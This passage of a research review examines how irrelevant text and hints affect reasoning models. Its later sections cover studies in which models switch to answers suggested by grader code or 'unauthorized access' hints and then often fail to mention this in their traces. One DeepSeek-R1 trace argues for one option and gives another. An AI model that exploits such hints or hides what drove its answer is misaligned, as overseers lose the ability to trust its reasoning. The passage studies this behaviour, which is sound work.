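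Those are still large falls, but they vary greatly between tasks. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Clean | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| BBEH-Mini (mostly logic) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
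| MuSiQue (combining facts from documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |

A competition problem is self-contained, so a document about related concepts can hardly change the question. In MuSiQue, the model has to find its evidence among the documents and may pick a misleading one over the right one. The low score on MuSiQue may therefore reflect a failure to select evidence more than a failure to reason from it.

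NoisyBench also lacks GSM-DC's guarantee that the added text is irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for the reasoning questions, and a language model then checked that they neither altered the question nor gave away the answer. The filtering removed only 2.7% of the samples, while the model auditors in the GSM-NoOp rerun rejected most of the distractors they saw. Those distractors were a different kind of text, but the low rejection rate still suggests that NoisyBench's check was lenient. Some of the 35-point fall on BBEH-Mini could come from passages that change the problem.

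### Longer traces in one study, shorter in another

NoisyBench sorted the added texts by their similarity in meaning to the question. Models wrote longer traces and scored lower when the text was more similar. Since the comparison included both random documents and hard negatives, similarity partly reflects the type of noise. NoisyBench also sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With hard negatives, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark examined. The paper concludes that extra reasoning can make performance worse, but a confused model may both write more and get the answer wrong. Showing that length itself lowers accuracy would require changing it directly, for example by cutting traces short.

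They also found that the models became less certain about their next words as the number of hard negatives rose from zero to ten. This fits the link they found between a small Qwen model's errors and its attention to useless text.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that irrelevant text made traces shorter. When they placed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before Olympiad-level mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In a separate analysis of easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only about 12% sooner, but the rest of the trace shrank by 36%, so most of the missing text was checking and reconsideration.

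To test whether the irrelevant text itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and let the model continue from the same place under different conditions. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt. Because the reasoning up to that point was identical, this is much stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of average lengths.

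Accuracy doesn't always fall much when traces get shorter. The study's largest reduction in trace length, 74%, was for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions that followed another question in a conversation, and its accuracy fell by only about 1 point.

The two studies' results may differ because their distractors resemble the question to different degrees. Shakespeare has no plausible connection to a mathematics problem, and the models usually dismissed it in a few words. A passage about the same concepts as the question gives the model something to examine. Even in NoisyBench, there was a weak tendency for longer distractors to produce shorter outputs. Long irrelevant text may therefore suppress checking, while text that resembles the question may prompt more reasoning, much of it wasted. No experiment on trace length has yet varied the distractor's length and its resemblance to the question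 separately.

### Training models to ignore distractors

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems with up to 15 steps. They measured its step accuracy on problems with and without distractors, including some with more steps than any in training.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, without |
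|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% | 17.1% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors and did not lower it on problems without them. The training hardly helped with longer solutions. Even without distractors, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 19.9% on problems that needed more than 15 steps, so solution length became a much greater obstacle for this model than irrelevant information.

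In the training set with "few" distractors, problems of 11 to 15 steps had none, so much of the set should have resembled the clean one. Yet the model trained on it scored about 15 points lower on clean problems than the model trained on clean data. Something other than the number of distractors, perhaps variation between training runs, must have affected the scores. This weakens the claim that harder distractors make better training material, but not the much larger finding that some exposure to distractors helps.

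NoisyBench trained three models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on a separate dataset of questions, distractors and hints. An ordinary reward gives a model credit for a correct final answer even if it relied on a distractor or remembered the answer. The paper's Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) adds credit for finding the right evidence. The model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked part of its trace, and a judge model compares this with the known useful passage and awards 1 or 0. These are the resulting harmonic means on NoisyBench with hard negatives.

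| Model | Before training | Imitating example responses | Answer reward | Answer reward plus RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Adding RARE to the answer reward raised each model's score by about 2 points. For the two smaller models, most of the total improvement came from the answer reward. The paper also reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores behind that average is 44.7, so the true gain is less than half as large. The share of traces that followed a distractor fell during training with RARE, which suggests that the reward works at least partly as intended.

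Imitation worked well on GSM-DC but made two of these three models worse, probably because the studies tested different things. Yang and colleagues trained and tested on problems from the same templates, and did not check whether their model lost other abilities. NoisyBench tested models on 11 datasets outside the training data, and its researchers attribute the drops to forgetting. Training on distractors can teach a model to handle a familiar kind of problem, but the GSM-DC result gives little reason to expect that skill to transfer.

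Yang and colleagues also tried checking steps while the model solved a problem. The model proposed several next steps, a second model scored the partial solutions, and the first model continued only the best ones. On the longer problems with distractors, this raised step accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2% for the model trained with many distractors. The scoring model might improve with cleaner data, since one of its printed training examples marks a necessary quantity as unnecessary.

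### Tests on later models

The results on both benchmarks come from older models. The newest models tested on NoisyBench are from 2025, and nobody appears to have rerun either benchmark on models from the second half of 2026. Other tests of newer models have had mixed results.

Random text now does little harm to average scores. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of them, even with reasoning off. But accuracy rose on some individual questions and fell on others. In MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell 10 points more than expected from chance for GPT-5.5 and 26 points more for GPT-5.4. Allowing GPT-5.4 even a little reasoning greatly reduced this instability, but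 high effort did not eliminate it.

Models still struggle with problems that need long solutions. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) gave models the reference lists of many scientific papers and asked whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. When the chain had 16 or 32 papers, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Neither changing the type of irrelevant text, for instance from computer code to Wikipedia articles, nor increasing reasoning effort made a reliable difference.

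Searching is harder in the citation task than in GSM-DC. In the supermarket problem, a solver can work backwards from the Meat Markets, because each statement names the next quantity to look up. In the citation task, a paper may cite or be cited by several others, and nothing indicates which of them leads to the target. Tran and Saparov also include dead ends that are as long as the true path, and a solver has to follow these to rule them out. A longer path therefore means more searching as well as more steps.

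## Hints that suggest a method or give part of the solution

Guiding hints are most informative on questions that a model gets wrong. If the model fails the original question but succeeds with a hint, it probably lacked what the hint supplied. Suppose a model answers that James runs 180 metres a week, then corrects this to 540 when told to count the weekly sprints first. The model could evidently multiply, but hadn't accounted for him running on three days. If the hint doesn't help, either the model had trouble with a different step or it didn't use the hint.

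### How much a successful hint reveals

Suppose a solution has three steps, and a model gets them right with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, independently of each other. Its accuracy without help is

$$A_0 = p_1 p_2 p_3.$$

If a problem takes three steps, all needed for a correct answer, and the model gets step $i$ right with probability $p_i$ once the earlier steps are right, its accuracy without a hint is $A_0 = p_1 p_2 p_3$. A hint that supplies the first step raises accuracy to $A_1 = p_2 p_3$, so $A_0/A_1 = p_1$. If accuracy doubles from 30% to 60%, the model was getting the first step right half the time. If the hint supplies the first two steps, the same comparison gives only the product $p_1 p_2$, which doesn't show which of the two steps causes the errors.

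The more of the solution a hint gives, the less a correct answer shows about the model. The hint "James runs 9 sprints of 60 metres" would help a model that had overlooked the number of sessions, misread the length of the sprints or misunderstood the question, so a correct answer shows only that the model can multiply 9 by 60. Any single success may also be luck, since a model that fails once might succeed on a second attempt without a hint.

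Failure after such a generous hint is more informative, because little work remains. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) used such hints to separate two skills in competitive programming, finding an algorithm and writing the code. It tested 19 models on 83 contest problems, with and without an editorial, which is an expert's explanation in words of a correct algorithm. The editorials raised the average success rate from 23.2% to 37.7%, and GPT-5's from 67.5% to 83.1%. On the hardest third of the problems, the average rose only from 8.0% to 16.5%.

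Hadhoud and colleagues plausibly attribute the remaining failures to implementation, though a model may also misunderstand an editorial. They also asked each model to write its own editorial before coding. This made no difference on average (23.1%), so the benefit of the experts' editorials did not come merely from having a plan. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, as its success rate rose from 28.9% to 45.8% with its own editorials and to 43.4% with the experts'. R1's improvement with the experts' editorials therefore doesn't show that it couldn't find the algorithms, because it did at least as well when it had to describe them itself.

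### Five levels of help

In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) varied the amount of help on the same problems. They collected 151 exam-style problems that each define a new concept and then ask three increasingly difficult sub-questions. In one problem, a sequence of points on an 8-by-8 grid must move 3 units along one axis and 4 along the other at every step. The first sub-question asks where the sequence can go from (3, 3). The second asks whether (3, 2) and (4, 4) can both appear in a sequence whose rules would put both points in even positions. They can't, because each step changes the sum of the coordinates by an odd number, so the sums in even positions are all odd or all even, and these two points have sums of 5 and 8. The third asks for a proof that no sequence can include all 64 points.

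The alternation between odd and even sums is also useful in that proof, so a solution to the second part can supply an important idea. A solution to the first part mostly confirms how the points move.

Tu and colleagues tested eight models on the third part under five conditions.

| Help with the third part | Gain in accuracy over no hint |
|---|---|
| No hint | None |
| Correct solution to the first part | 2.8 to 13.8 points, average 5.5 |
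| Correct solution to the second part | 0.7 to 17.4 points, average 8.0 |
| Model-written solutions to both parts | More than either correct solution alone |
| Correct solutions to both parts | The largest gain |

On average, the solution closer to the final question helped more. The smallest gain was 0.7 points, or about one problem, so the second solution made no detectable difference for at least one model. The model-written solutions contained some errors, but having both parts still helped more than having one correct part.

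Even with both correct solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only about 30% of the problems, compared with about 21% without a hint. By the calculation above, it would get the first two parts right about 70% of the time and the last part, given the others, only 30% of the time. This estimate is rough because a model can sometimes prove the last part without solving the others. But it conflicts with the conclusion in *H²R* that the main bottleneck is producing reliable intermediate results rather than using them, since this model still failed most of the problems when the prompt included those results.

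That conclusion comes from sorting this model's results by whether the model-written solutions to the first two parts were correct. It solved the third part 57.1% of the time when both solutions were correct, 33.3% when only the first was wrong, 38.1% when only the second was wrong and 23.8% when both were wrong. Tu and colleagues interpret this as errors carrying over into the final answer, but harder problems probably produce more errors in all three parts, even if no error causes another. They also describe errors in the first part as far more damaging than errors in the second. All four percentages are multiples of 1/21, so if each group contained 21 problems, the difference between 33.3% and 38.1% is a single problem. A better test would insert an error into a correct solution and leave the problem unchanged.

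### When more of the solution doesn't help

If each additional piece of a solution removes some work, accuracy should rise steadily as the hint grows. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics. (A different team wrote the missing-premise questions.) The researchers gave increasingly long openings of traces from the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which doesn't write long traces of its own. When a partial trace was enough, the instruct model needed only 27.5% of the trace's sections and 11.9% of its tokens.

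Longer hints did not reliably help. The model solved only 25% to 32% of problems consistently once a hint was long enough, meaning that it also succeeded with every longer hint. It solved the rest with a hint of one length but failed with a longer one. *Hint Tuning* concludes that a few pivotal steps matter more than the amount of reasoning, and that additional sections can distract the model.

Chance could produce much of this pattern. The algorithm in *Hint Tuning* draws one answer at each hint length. Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time once the hint includes the pivotal step, however much longer the hint gets. Its answers at the next ten lengths would then all be correct only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). Sampling many answers at each length would show whether accuracy falls as hints get longer.

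The way the researchers divided the traces may also matter. A new section starts at expressions such as "wait", "actually" and "hold on", which often introduce a correction. A hint that stops just before one of these can end with an error that the original trace later corrects. Adding the next section might then help the model solve the problem by correcting that error rather than by supplying a missing idea.

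A long excerpt from the start of a solution may also contain the answer. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave each of ten models mathematics problems that it had solved at most once in eight attempts, and began its reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace. With this help, the models solved 26.7% of their problems on average, but 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes rejected a correct answer in the trace and switched to a wrong approach, so failure after a hint doesn't always mean that the model needed different information.

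On hard problems common to all ten models, no model solved more than 9.2% with help. Even 9.2% may not be an improvement, because a problem solved once in eight attempts without help has an observed success rate of 12.5%. When Li and Goyal gave the same kind of help on problems that the models could already solve, accuracy stayed above 98%. Unfamiliar text at the start of a trace therefore doesn't disrupt reasoning in general, although models may recover from it more easily on easy problems.

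For programming problems, Li and Goyal measured how much the hint alone contributed by ending the model's reasoning right after the borrowed text and forcing it to answer. With the longer hints, most models did at least as well this way as when they could continue reasoning. Their successes therefore don't show that they built on the hint, since the borrowed text alone was enough.

### Step-by-step hints and the traces they produce

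*HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model a whole plan as a series of hints. GPT-5.2 wrote an average of 8 to 14 hints per problem, depending on the dataset. For most problems, it worked from the full solution, with instructions not to reveal the answer. The small model received one hint at a time and wrote the next piece of its solution after each.

Summaries of three traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, all on one problem about a game, show how hints can help but not how often they help in this way. Without hints, the model made valid local deductions but missed a constraint on the whole problem, and repeatedly wrote "getting stuck here". With seven hints from GPT-5.2, it identified the pattern in the game's states and reached the correct answer. It also succeeded with seven hints from a small model trained to write them, although the first hint was poor and the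 trace left some steps implicit.

With GPT-5.2's hints, the same model solved 20 of 29 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 6 without them. But its traces without hints averaged only 929 tokens. When *Hint Tuning* tested the same model with room for much longer traces, its accuracy without hints was far higher.

| Benchmark | No hints, *HintMR* | GPT-5.2 hints, *HintMR* | No hints, *Hint Tuning* |
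|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.9% (920 tokens) | 82.4% (1,180 tokens) | 92.6% (4,098 tokens) |
| AIME 2024 | 20.7% (929 tokens) | 69.0% (781 tokens) | 53.8% (12,959 tokens) |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% (901 tokens) | 20.0% (872 tokens) | 37.9% (14,576 tokens) |

The comparison is imperfect because Hossain and colleagues used only 74 of the MATH-500 problems and 15 from AIME 2025, and ran compressed versions of the models where they could. Still, differences this large suggest that their setup prevented the model from reasoning at its usual length. On MATH-500, the hints did not bring the model up to its normal unaided level, and in many cases they may have replaced reasoning it could have done itself. When a hint turns a wrong answer into a right one in this setup, that can't show that the model lacked the idea in the hint, because it may only have been unable to reason long enough to find it.

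On AIME 2024, the hinted score is higher than even the long unaided score, so the plan probably helped there. The 2025 hints helped much less, possibly because GPT-5.2 had only the final answer to work from, without a solution. However, with 15 problems, the gain from 13.3% to 20.0% is only one more problem solved.

Hints from a small model without special training often lowered accuracy. With these hints, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's score fell from 75.7% to 54.1% on MATH-500 and from 46.7% to 36.0% on a set of olympiad-style problems. Solving a problem in stages with a hint at each stage is therefore not enough to raise accuracy, and the content of the hints matters. These results don't show how the staged procedure alone affects accuracy, because bad hints can mislead a model. A researcher could test this by replacing every hint with "continue with the next step".

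### The guidance in Math-RoB

In an earlier study, *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested much stronger models on their benchmark Math-RoB. They added "auxiliary guidance", which was a rule that changed the problem, such as an instruction to read every minus sign as a plus sign. The guidance lowered accuracy by 5.0% to 7.5% in Qwen2.5 models and by 5.0% in DeepSeek-V3. Because it changed the problem, these drops don't show that advice on how to solve a problem hurts these models.

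One question defines $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(x) = x + 1$ and asks for $g(f(5) - 1)$. Normally, $f(5)$ is 7 and the answer is $g(6) = 7$. Under the rule, $f(5)$ becomes 13 and the answer is $g(14) = 15$. A model that answers 7 has solved the original problem but failed to apply the rule. The question tests whether a model can follow an unusual convention, which is a different skill from using a hint.

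The reported falls don't appear to measure the effect of that rule. They match a table that compares the original questions with versions in which Yu and colleagues had changed the operators in the formulas. Those versions print $f(x) = 2x + 3$ and contain no added guidance, so the falls can't be explained by guidance conflicting with the models' own methods or distracting them by lengthening the prompt. The models did slightly worse on a new set of problems. There were only 40 questions, so falls of 5.0 and 7.5 points correspond to two and three questions.

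When the prompt did contain the rule, adding an example of how to apply it ("if you see $a - b$, treat it as $a + b$") helped models follow the rule and improved their accuracy, which is the opposite of the effect the headline figures suggest. The example is closer to a guiding hint, since it clarifies the task without solving any of it.

### A control with no useful content

A hint changes more than the information available to the model. It lengthens the prompt, draws attention to part of the question and may signal that the problem is hard. To separate these effects from the hint's content, researchers need a placebo, an equally long hint in the same position and format that contains nothing useful. For "Count the weekly sprints first", a placebo might be "Read the whole question carefully". With accuracies $A_0$ for no hint, $A_p$ for the placebo and $A_h$ for the real hint,

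$$A_h - A_0 = (A_h - A_p) + (A_p - A_0).$$

The first difference on the right is the effect of the hint's content, and the second is the effect of adding any hint at all. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used this design to test explanations. It gave model judges a real explanation, a placebo or neither, and their accuracy was 47.9%, 45.8% and 45.0% respectively. Compared with giving neither, accuracy was 2.9 points higher with real explanations and 0.8 points higher with the placebo, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

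Tests of hints need a condition with no hint, because a placebo hint that lowers accuracy can make a useless hint look good. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) tested hints about the roles of objects in images. Qwen3 scored about 5 points higher with correct hints than with hints that swapped the roles. But compared with no hint, correct hints lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and swapped hints lowered it by 5.7, so the whole advantage came from the harm done by the swapped hints. Using a hint from another mathematics problem as the placebo carries the same risk, because it is effectively a distractor.

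Tu and colleagues used hints from other problems as a control, but only in training. They trained models to solve problems with hints and then tested them without any. On 46 test problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.6% after training without hints, 21.7% after training with hints from other problems and 34.8% after training with relevant hints. The relevance of the hints therefore affected what the model learned, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain from a hint in the prompt depends on its content. Neither *HintMR* nor *Hint Tuning* includes a placebo that would show this.

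Matching the length of hints is particularly important when models write them. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, longer hints from small models were associated with smaller gains, including in a hand-checked sample of 100 examples of similar difficulty. But the longer hints also contained more repetition, stray formatting instructions and unrelated statements. Padding a good hint with neutral text, or shortening a bad one without changing its advice, would separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

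## Hints that state an answer: how often models follow and mention them

With an answer hint, unlike a guiding hint, a model can copy the answer without doing any work. This makes answer hints useful for testing reasoning traces. If a model changes its answer because of a hint, researchers know one thing that influenced the answer and can check whether the trace mentions it.

Suppose the problem about James is a multiple-choice question with the options 180, 540, 720 and 1,260 metres. Researchers ask it without a hint, and the model chooses 540. They ask again with a hint that points to 180, and keep the case only if the model switches to 180. Then they, or another model, check whether the second trace mentions the hint.

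Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young recounts in *Lie to Me*, they found that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A 2026 replication used the same six kinds, taking three from prompt files that Anthropic had released and rebuilding the other three from the wording in the 2025 paper.

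| Hint | What the model sees if the hint points to option A |
|---|---|
| User's opinion | The user thinks the answer is A but is curious to hear the model's view. |
| Earlier answer | The conversation already contains a reply choosing A, which the researchers wrote in the model's name. The user asks for the reasoning and tells the model not to anchor on that reply. |
| Visual marker | Ten solved examples have a black square beside the right option. In the real question, the square is beside A. |
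| Metadata | A block of data before the question lists A as the answer. |
| Grader code | A short program, labelled as hidden from the model, accepts only A. |
| Unauthorized access | A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the system, that the answer is A, and that it can decide whether to use this. |

Following these hints is sometimes reasonable. The black square marks the right option in all ten examples, so a model that relies on it is following a real pattern. Using the grader code is closer to cheating. In both cases, someone who reads the trace would want to know where the answer came from.

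### Switches that would have happened anyway

A model can also switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, since its answers vary between runs and any change in wording can affect a close choice. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), models switched for such reasons about 1% to 5% of the time, while the hints made reasoning models switch about 10% to 30% of the time.

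With four options, researchers can estimate the effect of chance from the other switches. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which the model moves to the hinted option, and $q$ the share on which it moves to either of the two options that are neither hinted nor its original choice. The hint gives the model no reason to pick those two, so $q$ measures chance. If chance switches spread evenly over the three new options, each of those two receives $q/2$, and so does the hinted option. The share of questions on which the hint caused the switch is then

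$$p - \frac{q}{2}.$$

If a model switches to the hinted option on 24% of questions and to the other two options on a combined 4%, chance accounts for about 2 of the 24 percentage points and the hint accounts for the other 22.

With $n$ options, the chance term is $q/(n-2)$. The fraction of the switches to the hinted option that the hint caused is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p},$$

which is about 0.92 in this example. Chance switches presumably seldom come with an acknowledgement, so they lower the measured rate. Dividing that rate by $\alpha$ corrects for this. If the traces acknowledge the hint in 11 of 24 switches, the raw rate is 46% and the corrected rate is 50%. The score for mentions in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes a factor for the same purpose.

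The assumption of an even spread isn't true of individual questions. In the problem about James, a careless solver is more likely to arrive at 180 than at 1,260. Choosing the hinted option at random from the wrong ones, as Young does, removes this bias on average.

Random choice doesn't help when the hint is right. A right hint can only cause a switch on a question that the model first got wrong, and the model may well solve such a question on a second try anyway. In the 2026 replication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the right answer about 15% of the time when asked again without a hint, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31% of the time. If a model moves to the right answer on 24 of 100 such questions with a hint but would have done so on 15 of them anyway, the hint caused only 9 switches, but the correction above would still count 22. Even if the model acknowledged the hint in all 9, its corrected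 acknowledgement rate would be only 41%.

*CRoS* (2026) avoids most of this by using wrong hints on questions that the model solves unaided. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to produce the hinted answer by chance.

### Newer models still follow hints

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 4, a report published with the models in May 2025, that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than earlier models, and "in some settings essentially not at all". In its later system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, it described its hint-based tests as no longer informative because the models had stopped misbehaving in the ways the tests relied on.

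The 2026 replication contradicts this. It covered ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six reasoning models with publicly released weights. People mostly designed the experiments, and an AI system ran them. Each model answered 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 250 or 500 from MMLU, except that Sonnet 4.5 answered 2,994 from MMLU.

All thirty models followed some wrong hints. The newer Claude models followed them less often than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, but far more often than "essentially not at all". The problem persists in better models. Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints more often than any other Claude model, and the newest GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash models followed them at least as often as the Claude models did.

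How often a model follows a wrong hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a wrong answer because the user favored it, but it followed the black square on 24% of eligible questions and the grader code even more often. A test that used only users' opinions would have made it seem that the model almost never follows hints. Almost all the models also followed wrong hints more often on GPQA than on MMLU, perhaps because GPQA's questions are harder and the models were less sure of their own answers.

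Models followed right hints more often than wrong ones. Some of this difference comes from models solving the question on the second attempt, but a model that checks a hint against its own working would also accept more right hints. The figures for right hints are much less precise, because a right hint can only make a difference on questions a model would otherwise get wrong, and strong models get few wrong. On MMLU, Sonnet 4.5 had 238 such questions and each of the other models had between 14 and 63. On GPQA, models had between 11 and 83.

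### Models acknowledge wrong hints more than right ones

In the replication, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the traces by the stricter standard for acknowledgement, which requires relying on the hint, not just citing it as confirmation. By this standard, all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points.

Some of that gap comes from models that solved the question themselves on the second attempt, so they had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. To check this, the replication sampled five answers without a hint for each question that a model had got wrong, and dropped the question if any of the five was right. This removed about 41% of the questions and reduced the median gap to 19 points. Some solvable questions would still have remained, because a model with a 20% chance of solving a question fails all five times about a third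 of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

The standard for acknowledgement also accounts for some of the gap. A model may mention a correct hint and then work out the answer properly, which leaves it unclear whether the answer depended on the hint. When any mention counted as acknowledgement, the median gap was 21 points. That figure includes questions that models sometimes solve unaided, so applying both adjustments together might shrink the gap further. Still, the gap remained in all thirty models after each adjustment, so the difference is probably real.

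A likely reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working. If a model calculates 540 and then answers 180, its trace needs to explain the change, and the hint is the obvious explanation. A right hint creates no such conflict. If the model first answers 720 because it used the sister's 80-metre sprints, a hint pointing to 540 may prompt it to look for the mistake and reach 540 through a correct calculation. The trace would then record the calculation accurately but omit what prompted the search. This is one reason not to treat a missing mention of the hint as proof that a trace is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues this point in detail.

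These results also suggest that tests with only wrong hints overestimate how often models acknowledge hints in general. Outside tests, people often suggest correct answers, and models are less likely to mention those than wrong ones.

The judge could read only summaries of the traces from all the GPT and Gemini models and from newer Claude models such as Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. A summary may omit a mention of the hint that appears in the full trace, so these models' acknowledgement rates aren't comparable with those of models whose full traces are available. Comparing one model's rates for right and wrong hints is safer, provided its summaries omit mentions of each equally often. The GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, whereas GPT-5 often did. OpenAI shows only summaries for both, so summarizing alone doesn't explain the difference, but a change in how OpenAI writes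 the summaries could.

### The missing DeepSeek-R1 result

In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and acknowledged them far more often. A faulty copy of the model is an unlikely cause, since R1 produced the same results, within the margin of error, when hosted by two different companies. The host that Chen and colleagues used in 2025 may have been less reliable, but nobody has established this, and the difference in follow rates remains unexplained.

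Much of the difference in acknowledgement rates probably comes from using a different judge. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, found far fewer acknowledgements in the same traces than Opus 4.8 did, and its rate was close to the one Chen and colleagues published.

One of the disputed traces shows how hard the decision can be. The question is about an 87-year-old woman who understands that she will die without insulin and refuses it. R1 reasoned that the doctors should offer insulin but respect her refusal, which is option C. It noted that the grader code accepted only B, a court order to appoint a guardian, and wrote at one point that it would "go with that". It then argued for C again and ended its trace there, but its final response was B.

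Opus 4.8 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint, since R1's own reasoning pointed to C and only the code pointed to B. Claude 3 Opus judged that it didn't, because R1 mostly argued against using the code. Opus 4.8 is almost certainly right that the code caused R1 to answer B. But it had to infer this from the mismatch between the trace and the response, because R1 never settles on B in the trace, and a reader who saw only the trace would expect the answer to be C.

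The judges also disagreed about a contract law question with a correct hint. R1 worked through the relevant rule, reached B, and noted that the metadata also gave B and that it "should align with that". Claude 3 Opus counted this as an acknowledgement, but Opus 4.8 did not, because it decided that R1 would have reached B anyway. The judges therefore differ in how they assess whether the answer depended on the hint, and it is not simply that the newer one is more lenient. Nobody can verify that dependence from a trace alone.

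### Twelve open-weight models

Young's *Lie to Me* provides a larger set of full traces, from 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Young ran each of six hints 5,976 times. Three are the expert, the claimed earlier answer and the fake answer key. Another describes an automated grading system that expects a certain letter, and a fifth attributes the answer to unauthorized access to an answer key. The sixth adds no text but reorders the options so that the target answer comes first.

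Models switched to the hinted answer in 20% (MiniMax-M2.5) to 45% (Qwen3.5-27B) of runs. This table gives the results by hint. The percentages of runs come from Young's counts, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether models acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Share of runs | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 54% | 79.4% |
| Grading system | 2,829 | 47% | 77.7% |
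| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 34% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 26% | 69.9% |
| Claimed earlier answer | 650 | 11% | 35.5% |
| Reordered options | 186 | 3% | Not judged |

Young suggests that models find it harder to admit to social pressure, from an expert or from their own past answer, than to mention a rule they are breaking. That may be true, but the low rate for earlier answers may also be partly due to chance switches, which Young doesn't correct for. Reordering the options is such a weak hint that its 186 switches give a rough idea of how many would happen anyway. If every hint had 186 chance switches, all unacknowledged, the corrected acknowledgement rate would be about 50% for earlier answers and 84% for unauthorized access, narrowing the gap from 44 points to 34. But reordering can itself cause switches, so the true correction may be smaller.

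Acknowledgement rates also differ widely between models, from 89.9% of followed hints for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash. Model size explains little of this difference. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 81.0% and 56.3%. Rates also vary by hint within a single model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grading system hint in 96.4% of the cases where it followed it, but the professor hint in only 24.2%.

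That last figure depends heavily on how the traces are scored. In his companion paper on measurement, Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. Searching for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Passing the traces without a match to a panel of three models raised it to 82.6%. Asking Sonnet 4 to look for reliance on the hint gave 69.7%.

For the professor hint, the search with the panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of traces, while Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%. In 883 traces only the search with the panel found one, and the reverse happened in 2. So models that followed the professor nearly always mentioned the professor, and the dispute is about whether they presented this as a reason for their answer. Changing the method moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from ninth to third, which contradicts the description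 of the rankings as stable in *Lie to Me*.

Young's results for DeepSeek-R1 closely match the replication, not Chen and colleagues' study. Sonnet 4 classified 74.8% of DeepSeek-R1's switches as acknowledging the hint, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young points out that his hints are more explicit. For example, the professor in his hint has credentials and a "well-established answer", and he describes the grading system in plain English instead of code. More explicit hints are probably easier to mention, but the replication kept the original wording and still found a much higher rate than 39%, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

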